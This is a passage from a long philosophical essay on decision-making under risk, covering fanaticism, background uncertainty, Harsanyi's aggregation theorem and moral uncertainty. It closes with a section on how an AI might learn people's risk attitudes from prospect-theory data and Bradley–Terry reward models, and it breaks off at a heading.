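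The first result requires the tails of the distribution to be at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution. A normal distribution isn't enough, however wide it is. For any total t far enough below its centre, nearly all the probability below t lies within one life of t, so the safe option always keeps an advantage at some totals. The argument therefore depends on how likely we think extremely low totals are, and evidence about that is hard to find.

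It also assumes that the unaffected value is independent of what the options achieve. This could easily be false. A donor who doesn't know how much the welfare of fish matters is uncertain about both the value of past fish and the value of helping fish today, and these uncertainties are correlated.

### Whether the past should matter

It seems odd that what we know about prehistoric animals could decide whether we may save someone's life. Wilkinson counts this sensitivity to far-off events as a reason against rejecting fanaticism.

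The problem is milder for Tarsney's rule than for bounded utility, because adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes which option dominates. Learning that the ancient Egyptians were happier than she had thought could change the chooser's verdict only if it also made her more or less unsure about the total value.

Learning the exact total would still change the verdict, as in the Indology Objection. If b is 20 billion lives, the chooser must take the one-in-a-billion option, but if she learned the total, she could save the one person instead. Russell replies that fanatics also violate the principle behind that objection, and his reply applies here too.

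A more direct defence is that someone who wants the whole world to go well is choosing between chances of reaching different totals. To compare those chances, she has to consider what she doesn't know about the rest of the world. Tarsney addresses his argument to people who give at least some weight to the world's total value. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes can ignore the past, and she may choose any of the three options. Whether she may choose the safe option can depend on whether she should care about the world's total value or only the difference she makes, and the rule doesn't settle that.

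### Small shifts in probability

A person who finds fanaticism absurd may want a theory that always ranks the safe bet higher. Tarsney argued in 2023 that any such theory must rank some options in a circle.

His argument begins with choices like voting, which slightly change a chance that already exists. Someone who stays home to watch television instead of voting gets a small, sure benefit whoever wins. Anyone who objects to giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a great one should presumably also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in an existing chance.

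Tarsney calls the resulting thesis General Anti-Fanaticism. According to this thesis, there is some benefit and some small probability for which we should always prefer adding the benefit to every possible outcome over shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how much better it is.

A wheel with three equally likely numbers can show how this leads to circular preferences. The person choosing always prefers saving one more life on every number to a one-in-three shift in probability. (A realistic threshold would be far lower but would require a much longer table.) The table gives the lives saved on each number.

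| Plan | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One starting point saves nobody on number 1 and three people on each of the other numbers. Compared with this, Plan 1 saves one more person in every outcome, while Plan 0 shifts a one-in-three probability from saving nobody to saving three. So she prefers Plan 1 to Plan 0. For the same reason, she prefers Plan 2 to Plan 1 and Plan 3 to Plan 2, even though Plan 3 is the same as Plan 0.

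With a threshold of one in a million, the wheel needs a million numbers. Each step saves one more person on every number but a million fewer on one of them. After a million steps, she is back where she started. An expected value maximiser would be indifferent at every step, because each plan saves the same number of people on average.

The argument needs only three premises: preferences should not be circular, every outcome could be at least slightly better, and a person should prefer the better of two certain outcomes. These assumptions are weaker than full transitivity, which the trilemma requires. Tarsney thinks an opponent's best option is to accept circular preferences. If her threshold is one in a billion, exploiting her would take about a billion trades. He still thinks the drawbacks of circular preferences are too great.

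Theories that avoid circles must therefore sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny shift in probability, even if their supporters adopted them to avoid fanaticism. Bounded utility is an example. Suppose the total number of good lives, past and future, will be a trillion if humanity survives and 100 billion if it soon dies out, and that the risk of extinction is 1%. Someone who applies the utility function n / (n + 1,000,000) to the total would give up the certainty of saving one person to reduce the risk of extinction by about one in 4.5 trillion. An expected value maximiser would need a reduction of about one in 900 billion, which is five times as large. As in the case of Utopia, the upper bound on utility makes the chooser more willing to take the long shot.

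Tail discounting doesn't help either. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1% risk of extinction is far above it, so even a tiny reduction in that risk can count in full. Kosonen likewise argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for prioritizing the far future.

### A range of permissible attitudes

In his 2026 book, Tarsney combines these results into a position he calls Constrained Permissivism. On this view, rationality rules out both fanaticism, because of the trouble with St Petersburg gambles, and General Anti-Fanaticism, because of the circle. Between these extremes, a person may maximise the expected value of any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, or have no settled preference between a safe bet and a long shot.

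The usual objection to unsettled preferences is that they can lead to plainly bad results. Suppose someone has no preference between the one-in-a-billion option and saving one person for certain, or between that option and saving two people for certain. She turns down a chance to save two people so that she can choose later between the one-in-a-billion option and saving one person. If she then saves one person, she has done worse than if she had saved two at the start.

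Tarsney's solution is that the chooser must not follow a plan if another available plan dominates it. Saving two people at the start dominates passing up that option and then saving one. So if she passes it up, she must intend to take the one-in-a-billion option later. Her first choice settles a preference that was open before. She can still change her mind, but a person with complete preferences can too.

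This leaves her free to act very much like a fanatic. She may rank any finite list of prospects with finite expected values exactly as expected value theory does. She can't be quite as thoroughly anti-fanatical, because the plans on the wheel form a finite list that General Anti-Fanaticism ranks in a circle. Unsettled preferences may not be rational at all, and *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, which Tarsney wrote with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, argues against them. Even if they are irrational, it is still permissible to have bounded utility.

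Tarsney's view allows two donors who agree about all the facts and values to choose differently, so one might save the person in front of her while the other bets on saving the trillion. That is a reasonable way to judge people who have already chosen, but it gives little help to a donor who is still deciding. Tarsney admits that his view might permit too much, and he appeals to background uncertainty to narrow the choice. But this narrowing favours long shots, so people who welcomed permissivism because it let them choose safe bets may find that it often doesn't.

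### Charity and extinction risk

Background uncertainty matters most in practice for donors who choose between saving lives now and trying to prevent human extinction. Bostrom's argument for the second choice, which Tarsney quotes, starts from an estimate that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives, many of them in digital form. Suppose this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and that a project reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Its expected value is then

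10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom gives a much lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰), but either number would outweigh anything a donor could achieve by other means.

Critics doubt that the future is worth so much. If every century carries a substantial risk of extinction, surviving this one probably doesn't gain us many more. The population could also stay well below what the available resources would support.

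A common reply is that we may be living in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk that will end if we survive it. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below about 0.1%. He adds that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a future on Bostrom's scale makes survival worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation. The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects that arguments of this form rely on a non-trivial probability for an implausible claim without offering substantial new evidence for it.

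Under the dominance rule, raising the stakes has almost no effect once the prize is much larger than the spread of background uncertainty. In Bostrom's example, the project has a 10⁻²² chance of bringing about the enormous future, so it would dominate saving one person only if b were at least about 10²² lives. Increasing the prize from 10⁵² to 10¹⁰⁰ lives wouldn't lower that requirement.

But the dominance rule may still favour more promising projects. Tarsney compares spending $3,500 to save a life, which is roughly what GiveWell's most cost-effective charity needs, with spending it to reduce the risk of extinction. For his cautious estimate, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, a tenth of it from biotechnology, and uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure that $250 billion could reduce the biotechnology risk by a hundredth. His optimistic estimate, from Todd, is that $100 billion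 could reduce the total risk by a full percentage point. If each dollar achieves as much as the last, the results are as follows.

| | Cautious estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same, if 1 in 100 surviving futures is vast | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Rough spread of uncertainty needed for dominance | 700 trillion lives | 300 billion lives |

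A future of 10 billion people per century for a billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives. If survival led to such a future, the cautious estimate would give the donation an expected value of 14,000 lives, compared with one for the health charity. But the dominance rule also requires the uncertainty in the last row.

Our uncertainty about past human lives is probably too small to make preventing extinction dominate the health charity. Tarsney puts it in the billions, because we don't know exactly how many people have lived or how good their lives were on average. Animals add far more uncertainty, because vertebrates have vastly outnumbered humans and we can't say whether their lives have been good or bad overall. Tarsney counts an average vertebrate as at least a ten-thousandth of a human and concludes that preventing extinction very likely dominates the health charity.

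He argues partly that even a one-in-100 chance of the optimistic estimate being right would be enough. Reflective Altruism objects to a similar argument, though here the doubtful number is the effect of a donation rather than the size of the future. The comparison also depends on how much a fish counts. A donor who gives animals no weight could still choose the health charity, even if the optimistic estimate is right.

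The rule gives people more freedom to refuse small chances of a great good in everyday life. Even someone without symptoms might be carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity. If the future is valuable enough, expected value theory could require people to avoid restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney's rule probably doesn't, because these precautions reduce the risk of extinction too little, given how much they disrupt a person's life, to dominate living normally.

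## When the goods and risks fall on many people

Counting the lives an option might save doesn't show how it divides the risk among the people in danger. Suppose a planner can try to rescue a thousand people in one of two ways. Under the independent scheme, each person has a separate 1% chance of rescue. Under the joint scheme, which matches the earlier 1% option, a single attempt has a 1% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody.

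| | Independent scheme | Joint scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of survival | 1% | 1% |
| Average number saved | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody survives | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 survive | less than 0.2% | 1% |

The two schemes offer each of the thousand people the same 1% chance of survival. Suppose better equipment raises the joint scheme's chance of success to 1.1%. Everyone who wants to live should then prefer the joint scheme. But a planner whose utility for saving n people is n / (n + 100) gets an expected utility of about 0.09 from the independent scheme and only 0.011 × 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.01 from the joint one. She chooses the independent scheme against the wishes of all thousand people, and would keep choosing it until the joint scheme had nearly a 10% chance of success.

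One can judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before the risk resolves, or ex post, by the possible distributions of results afterwards. The joint scheme is better for everyone ex ante, but the planner judges ex post and sees a 98.9% chance that nobody survives.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who maximises expected utility can be sure of never overriding people in this way only if she adds up their utilities. The theorem, which Kosonen sets beside her own results, has these premises:

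- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
- Ex ante Pareto: if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for some people and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

If u₁, u₂ and so on are the individual utilities, it follows that the planner's utility is

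W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where all the weights are positive. (W could also include a constant, which never affects a choice.) The proof is roughly this:

1. By the Pareto premise, two prospects that give each person the same expected utility are equally good overall. So W depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
2. Let a coin, fair or biased, decide between two prospects. Each person's expected utility then lies between the values it has under the two prospects, at a point that depends on the coin's bias. The planner's lies at the corresponding point, because she maximises expected utility as well.
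3. So W must change in a straight line between any two lists of utilities. Apart from the constant, only a weighted sum does that.

The weights are equal only if we also assume that the planner treats everyone alike. In the rescue, each person has a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, so an impartial planner's utility has to be proportional to the number of survivors. Under the theorem, she can't add any risk aversion of her own. If people are cautious about their own lives, their utility functions already include that caution, and so does the sum.

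The planner might answer that individual chances of survival aren't all that matters. If the thousand people are the last speakers of a language, near certainty that about ten of them will live may seem better than a 99% chance that none will. But if the speakers care about the language, their own utilities should reflect that, and they wouldn't all prefer the joint scheme. If she values the language apart from anyone's good, she is rejecting the Pareto premise and has to say how much of people's safety she would give up for it. Her utility function implies that she would let everyone's chance of survival fall from 9.9% to 1%.

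Judging by results doesn't always favour the independent scheme, either. Someone who cares about equal results has a reason to prefer the joint scheme, under which everyone lives or everyone dies, while the independent scheme leaves about ten people alive and 990 dead.

### Kosonen on bounded utility

The planner's utility function is bounded, and Kosonen shows that anyone who combines such a function with total utilitarianism will face this kind of problem. Total utilitarianism is the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being, which has no upper limit if any number of people might exist. A bounded utility function therefore cannot be linear in total well-being, whereas Harsanyi's weighted sum is linear.

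Kosonen gives a case in which the conflict remains even though people are as cautious about their own lives as the planner is about the total. In the version below, the numbers are happy years. Alice and the planner both use the utility function w / (w + 100), where w is Alice's own happy years when Alice uses it and everyone's combined happy years when the planner does.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
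| Alice, if she gambles | 115 | 90 |
| Alice, if she doesn't gamble | 100 | 100 |
| Ten other people in total, either way | 900 | 0 |

If Alice were the only person, her gain on heads would add 0.035 to utility and her loss on tails would subtract 0.026, so she and the planner would both favour the gamble. With the other people included, her loss on tails still subtracts 0.026 from the planner's utility, but her gain on heads adds only 0.001, because the total is already high. The planner therefore opposes the gamble, although it is better for Alice and doesn't affect anyone else.

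Any other bounded curve would lead to the same problem. Suppose Alice is offered an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of well-being. If the planner thought this gamble at least as good as doing nothing however much well-being other people had, then each further step up in the total would add at least as much utility as the step before it, and her utility would have no ceiling. Similarly, if she thought doing nothing at least as good as the gamble however badly off other people were, her utility would have no floor. So a planner whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor must change her mind about the gamble as other people's well-being changes. Alice's own prospects stay the same, so at some point the planner will disagree with her.

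Average utilitarianism avoids the problem if individual utility is bounded, because the average is then bounded too. But it implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with good but below-average lives, because the larger group can lower the average more.

Kosonen doesn't treat her result as an argument for small-probability discounting, because discounting also violates ex ante Pareto. Hong and Russell (2024) give a simple example in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*. A million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as zero, the lottery is no better than nothing for any of them, so by ex ante Pareto it is no better overall, even though somebody is certain to get a cake.

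### Goodsell on adding without limit

So far, ex ante Pareto seems to favour a planner who adds up well-being with no ceiling. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) shows that this planner faces problems too. One of his cases compares two schemes for giving well-being to Ann and Bob. Both depend on when a fair coin first lands heads. In one of them, the divided scheme, a separate fair coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets the larger amount.

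| Toss of first heads | Probability | Matching scheme | Total | Divided scheme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 each | 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 each | 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 each | 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 |

Under either scheme, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If only their prospects matter, the schemes are equally good. But the divided scheme produces 2 more units in total, no matter when the first heads comes.

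A limit on how good a single life can be would rule out this case, but not another of Goodsell's. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, counts the tosses, and then presses either a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there, where n is the number of tosses. You have to set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. No possible person's chance of existing depends on which button you choose. But if you choose red, God is sure to create 2ⁿ people on one planet or the other, and if you choose blue, there is an even chance of twice as many people and an even chance of none. The total populations then have these probabilities:

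| Button for Jupiter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Blue | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If the lives are good, red stochastically dominates blue, though it is better for no particular person. Goodsell concludes that we should give up the principle that prospects are equally good overall whenever they offer every possible person the same thing. He considers keeping it for prospects in which only finitely many people might exist. That version is consistent with his other assumptions, but the case of Ann and Bob is still a problem for it if welfare has no limit and the value of an outcome is its total welfare.

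The conflict doesn't require large stakes. Hong and Russell imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests, split into a red team and a blue team. Each team is divided into groups, with 2 to the power of n² people in group n, so the first group has 2 people, the second 16 and the third 512. In one game, the hotel tosses a coin to pick the winning team, then tosses another until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, everyone in the winning team's group n gets a cake. In the other game, the hotel doesn't pick a team and just tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n + 1 tosses, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake, but if the first toss lands heads, nobody does. Each guest has the same chance of getting a cake in both games.

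| Toss of first heads | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both teams can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The first game is certain to hand out more cakes, but it isn't better for any of the guests. To keep ex ante Pareto, we would have to deny that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better, or else reject one of two modest assumptions about trade-offs. One is that a large enough gain to other people can always make up for a loss to a few. Denying it means either caring less and less about people further down some list or saying that almost no policy is better than another, since nearly every policy harms someone.

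All these cases involve infinitely many possible results. With finitely many people and results, the expected total is the sum of everyone's expected well-being, so a planner who maximizes that total never rejects a prospect that is better for everyone. A planner with a ceiling can reject one in a case with only eleven people and a single coin toss. Both views therefore violate ex ante Pareto in some cases, but the principle is a much stronger objection to the ceiling.

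### Fairness, beliefs and attitudes to risk

Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner ignores fairness. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Bob need equally. Whether the doctor gives it to Ann or tosses a coin for it, one person is saved and the expected sum of utilities is the same, so the planner is indifferent. But the coin toss seems better, because it gives Bob a chance.

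Diamond objected to the premise that the planner satisfies the independence axiom. If she thinks it equally good to save Ann or Bob, the axiom implies that she should be indifferent between saving Ann and tossing a coin. One reply, as in Allais's problem, is that the outcomes are different, because dying after losing a fair toss isn't the same as dying because the doctor picked someone else. If the unfairness is a further harm to Bob, his utility can include it and the theorem still applies. This seems forced if Bob never finds out how the doctor chose, or wouldn't mind.

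Fairness of this kind doesn't favour either scheme for the thousand people, since both give everyone the same chance. It does matter in Kowalczyk's volcano case, where each voyage leaves someone with no chance of survival once the captain finds the address book. Kowalczyk treats this as no different from the case where the book is lost, but a follower of Diamond could disagree. That wouldn't by itself favour the small island, because sailing there leaves four people without a chance rather than one.

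Another difficulty is that people can agree on a policy for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have six extra happy years each or bet those years on tomorrow's weather. If it rains, Ann gets ten years and Bob gets none. If it stays dry, Bob gets ten and Ann gets none. Ann is 80% sure it will rain and Bob is 80% sure it will stay dry, so each expects eight years from the bet and prefers it. But the bet produces only ten years in total, while declining it produces twelve. A planner who adds up happy years should therefore reject the bet, whatever she thinks about the weather.

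Hong and Russell answer that ex ante Pareto should be about what is better for people, relative to a single set of probabilities, and not about what they prefer. This saves the principle, but the principle no longer requires the planner to respect people's actual preferences. Somebody also has to choose the probabilities, which are often what people disagree about most when the option is a long shot.

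Different attitudes to risk cause a similar problem, as the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020. Suppose Ann and Bob both follow Buchak's theory. Ann is cautious and squares the probability of an improvement, while Bob is bold and takes its square root. The table shows how many happy years each gets under two plans whose outcomes depend on a fair coin toss.

| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
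|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Ann scores Plan A at 4 and Plan B at 2.5, and Bob scores them at 7.1 and 6, so both prefer Plan A. But on heads, Plan A gives one of them ten years and the other four, while Plan B gives one ten and the other six. On tails, Plan A gives one of them nothing and the other four years, while Plan B gives one nothing and the other six. If it doesn't matter which of them gets which life, Plan B turns out better however the coin lands.

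Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because neither of them maximises expected utility. Hong and Russell suggest a reply like the one about beliefs, that what is better for Ann may differ from what she prefers given her attitude to risk. The planner must then decide which attitude to risk counts, and she can't do that by appealing to what everyone wants.

### When one theory claims enormous stakes

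The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. A utility function has no natural unit, so the planner needs some way to compare Ann's utilities with Bob's. If one person's survival had a weight of 1,000 and everyone else's had a weight of 1, the planner would save that person rather than 999 others. People also have an incentive to claim that they have a great deal at stake, and such claims are hard to check.

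Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the most prominent proposal, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons the theory gives for it. To calculate the expected value, we multiply each theory's figure by our confidence in that theory and add up the results. In Baker's first example, someone could tell a lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. She is one-third confident in Kantian ethics, which condemns lying, and two-thirds confident in utilitarianism.

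| | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

She should tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is probably right, because much more is at stake if Kant is correct. This sensitivity to stakes makes the proposal attractive, but it also leads to fanaticism. Suppose she is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory on which one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5. The remaining 0.001% of her confidence is in a theory on which the first is worth 5 and the second a million. The second option then has the higher expected value, about 15 to 10.

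The calculation assumes that both theories measure choiceworthiness on the same scale. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who developed the version Baker discusses, think many theories do. Baker points out that, if so, for every theory there is another that gives the same verdicts but multiplies the stakes by a million. Because the two also explain their verdicts in the same way, ordinary moral argument can't show that the inflated one is false.

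Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that doesn't depend on any particular way of comparing theories. It applies Harsanyi's theorem with moral theories in place of people. Suppose someone ranks prospects by expected utility, as does each theory she takes seriously, and she never goes against a ranking on which all the theories agree. Her utility is then a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight for each. If one theory's utility has no upper bound and the others are bounded, the sum has no upper bound. So she must be a fanatic too, however small the weight on the fanatical theory.

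Suppose a donor is 99% confident that the value of saving n lives is given by the bounded function n / (n + 1,000,000), and 1% confident that value rises linearly with the number of lives saved. She scales the two theories so that the first life saved has the same value under both.

| | Safe option | 1% option | One-in-a-billion option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bounded function, rescaled | 1 | 9.99 | 0.001 |
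| Weighted average, 1% on the straight line | 1 | 9.99 | 10.001 |

She narrowly prefers the one-in-a-billion option, although she is almost sure that it is the worst of the three. If her confidence in the straight line were only one in a million, she would turn down a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives but accept the same chance of saving a little over 10¹⁶. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this could be a reason not to use expected utility theory for moral uncertainty. If we do use it, arguments against fanaticism can change what we do only if they make us certain that fanaticism is false.

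A decision-maker might leave out theories she knows to be false, just as some philosophers would dismiss Pascal's mugger because we know he has no magic powers. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. It would be overconfident to claim to know that Kant was wrong to forbid some acts absolutely, or that the far future doesn't matter enormously.

She could also put a ceiling on choiceworthiness before averaging. Baker tries a function that levels off at 100, and the moderate theory wins, as it should. But suppose she has 49% confidence in a theory on which 100,000 units are at stake, and 51% in a theory that favours a different option and on which 10,000 are at stake. The ceiling reduces both figures to 100, so she follows the second theory, although the first has nearly as much of her confidence and ten times as much at stake.

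A deeper problem is that she should also be unsure whether a ceiling is appropriate. Far more depends on her choice under the rule without a ceiling than under the rule with one, so fanaticism returns when she weighs the two rules against each other. One possible reply is that she should follow the correct decision theory whether or not she knows which it is. Baker leaves open whether this reply works.

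### Giving every theory an equal say

Statistical normalisation aims to stop any theory from gaining influence just because it assigns higher stakes. The usual method rescales each theory's scores so that their variance across the available options is 1, then averages the scores, weighted by confidence in each theory. This works well in the donor's case. After normalisation, she takes the one-in-a-billion option only if she is more than about 51% confident in the straight line, and a bigger prize barely changes that figure.

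Baker objects that normalisation gives theories with equal credence equal influence, even when hardly anything is at stake according to one of them. He imagines someone who divides her confidence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion based on a film character, which teaches that we should take it easy. It seems she should give much more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence over her choice.

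The objection also applies to the case that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. With only two options, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size for every theory that doesn't rank them equally. The person who is two-thirds confident in utilitarianism would therefore tell the lie, as if the choice mattered no more under Kantian ethics than under utilitarianism.

Another problem is that the verdict can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the donor has a fourth option, a one-in-a-billion risk of killing 10¹⁵ people, and the bounded theory has a floor as far below zero as its ceiling is above. The straight-line theory gives the new option a score of minus a million, so normalisation squeezes that theory's other scores close together. The donor now has to be about 99.9% confident in the straight line before she prefers the original one-in-a-billion option to the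 1% option.

A cruder remedy is trimming, in which the donor sets aside the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to 5% of her confidence at each end, and averages the rest. A theory with 1% of her confidence then can't lead her to take the long shot. But one with 6% can, because the 1% left after trimming is enough to give the long shot a score of about 11. As with tail discounting, the result depends on which side of a cutoff the long shot falls. Trimming is more worrying when the scores come from people instead of theories. A policy that killed 4% of the population and slightly benefited everyone else would look like an improvement, because the trimmed average would leave out everyone who died.

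A moral parliament replaces averaging with debate, bargaining and voting. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. In a parliament of a hundred, the donor's straight-line theory would have a single delegate, who couldn't win a vote on the one-in-a-billion option alone, however many lives were at stake. But the delegate could offer to support the others on every other question in return for their votes on this one. The stakes can therefore influence the decision without settling it, unlike under plain averaging or normalisation. How much influence they have depends on the bargaining rules and on what the delegates have to trade. If the donor has only one decision to make, a minority has very little to offer.

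## Choosing on behalf of people: what an AI can learn and whose caution it should follow

An AI that acts for other people needs some attitude to risk. The obvious way to get one is to learn it from them, but people's choices don't fit any of the rules discussed so far.

*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gives the best-known description of how people actually choose. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth, and replace each probability with a decision weight. The weights are generally lower than the probabilities, but small probabilities tend to get too much weight. This may partly explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

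Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the weights with 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the gamble's certainty equivalent. The table gives the median certainty equivalents for some of the gambles.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
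|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning $200 | $2 | $10 |
| 99% chance of winning $200 | $198 | $188 |
| 1% chance of losing $200 | −$2 | −$3 |
| 99% chance of losing $200 | −$198 | −$190 |

The students sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it in the other two cases. This fourfold pattern held for 22 of the 25. To describe it, Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

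w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c),

where c had a median of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With c = 0.61, a 1% chance has a weight of about 5.5%, an even chance 42% and a 99% chance 91%.

Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 5.5% is an extrapolation. The students' answers suggest that it isn't far off, since they valued a 1% chance of $200 at 5% of the prize and a 1% chance of $400 at 3%. But the formula is unreliable at one in a billion, where it gives a weight of about three in a million. An AI that used this weight and counted every life equally would value the one-in-a-billion option at about 3 million lives, while an AI that maximised expected value would value it at 1,000.

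People show the opposite tendency when they learn the odds by experience. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let people sample from gambles without telling them the probabilities, and found that they gave rare events too little weight. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. If a gamble pays out 1% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it pay out.

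The reference point also matters, even when lives are at stake. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose to save the 200. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They could choose 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. Experiments on choosing for others are less consistent. Some find that people are more cautious than when they choose for themselves, and some find that they are less cautious.

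### Copying people or correcting them

An AI can't copy all these patterns, because they conflict. If it followed the majority in the disease problem, its choice would depend on whether someone had written "saved" or "die". It would give a 1% chance too much weight if it learned from people who had read the odds, and too little if it learned from people who had sampled the gamble.

This doesn't mean the AI should correct every departure from expected value. Someone who has read both descriptions of the disease might still prefer to save 200 people for certain. That would be ordinary risk aversion, which many philosophers think is reasonable. A sensible test is whether she would keep the preference after seeing both descriptions and properly understanding the odds. Preferences produced by framing should often change at that point, though a preference for caution may remain.

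Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give another reason to hesitate before correcting people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a risky bet, and the bet pays off. If her caution was only a means to having enough money, she has lost nothing she values. But if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her, even though she is richer. This is a good reason for an AI to respect her attitude when it invests her money, but a weaker one when it decides whom to rescue, because the user's discomfort with a gamble matters much less than whether other people live.

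### What a reward model learns

Developers commonly teach an AI what people want by showing annotators two outputs at a time and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each output a score that predicts these answers, and train the AI to get high scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances match the annotators' answers as closely as possible. For a single pair, the best fit is

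r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B).

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a modest good to nothing and 99% prefer a great good to nothing. If nothing has a reward of 0, the modest good gets ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2 and the great good gets ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6. An AI that maximises expected reward will give up the modest good for a chance p of the great one only if

p × 4.6 > 2.2,

so p has to be more than about 48%.

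This is true whether the great good is saving ten people or a trillion. The reward measures how much annotators agree that something is better than nothing, and almost everyone agrees about both goods. The AI would accept a 1% chance of the great good only if that good had a reward of about 220, which would require fewer than one annotator in 10⁹⁵ to prefer getting nothing. If the annotators were unanimous, no finite reward would fit perfectly, so the reward would keep rising during training and its size would depend on when the developer stopped.

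The AI looks extremely cautious, although no annotator has said anything about risk. It can also be too bold. If only 60% of annotators prefer the modest good to nothing, perhaps because its benefits are hard to notice, the modest good's reward falls to 0.4 and the AI gambles on the great one whenever the chance of success is above 9%.

A real reward model is a neural network that also scores outputs no annotator has seen, so it won't reproduce these figures exactly. But fitting it to comparisons doesn't make its scores proportional to value.

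More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because comparisons of sure outcomes do not reveal attitudes to risk. Everyone whose utility rises with the number of lives saved prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one, and saving one to saving nobody. The choosers whose utility for saving v lives is v, √v or v / (v + 1,000) would therefore give identical answers about sure outcomes, even though they each pick a different one of the three options.

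To tell these choosers apart, annotators have to compare gambles before anyone knows the result. If they see only results, 99 of every 100 attempts at the 1% option look the same as doing nothing, and the other looks wonderful. Neither judgement shows whether the attempt was a good idea. In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) tested a well-known agent of this kind in simple grid worlds. They concluded that the structure of the questions can leave the data with no information about risk, and that the learning algorithm does not explicitly model risk.

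Asking people directly about gambles would fill this gap, but their answers would also contain the distortions that Tversky and Kahneman measured. A reward model fitted to those answers could learn to overvalue a 1% chance because people do.

### When annotators disagree

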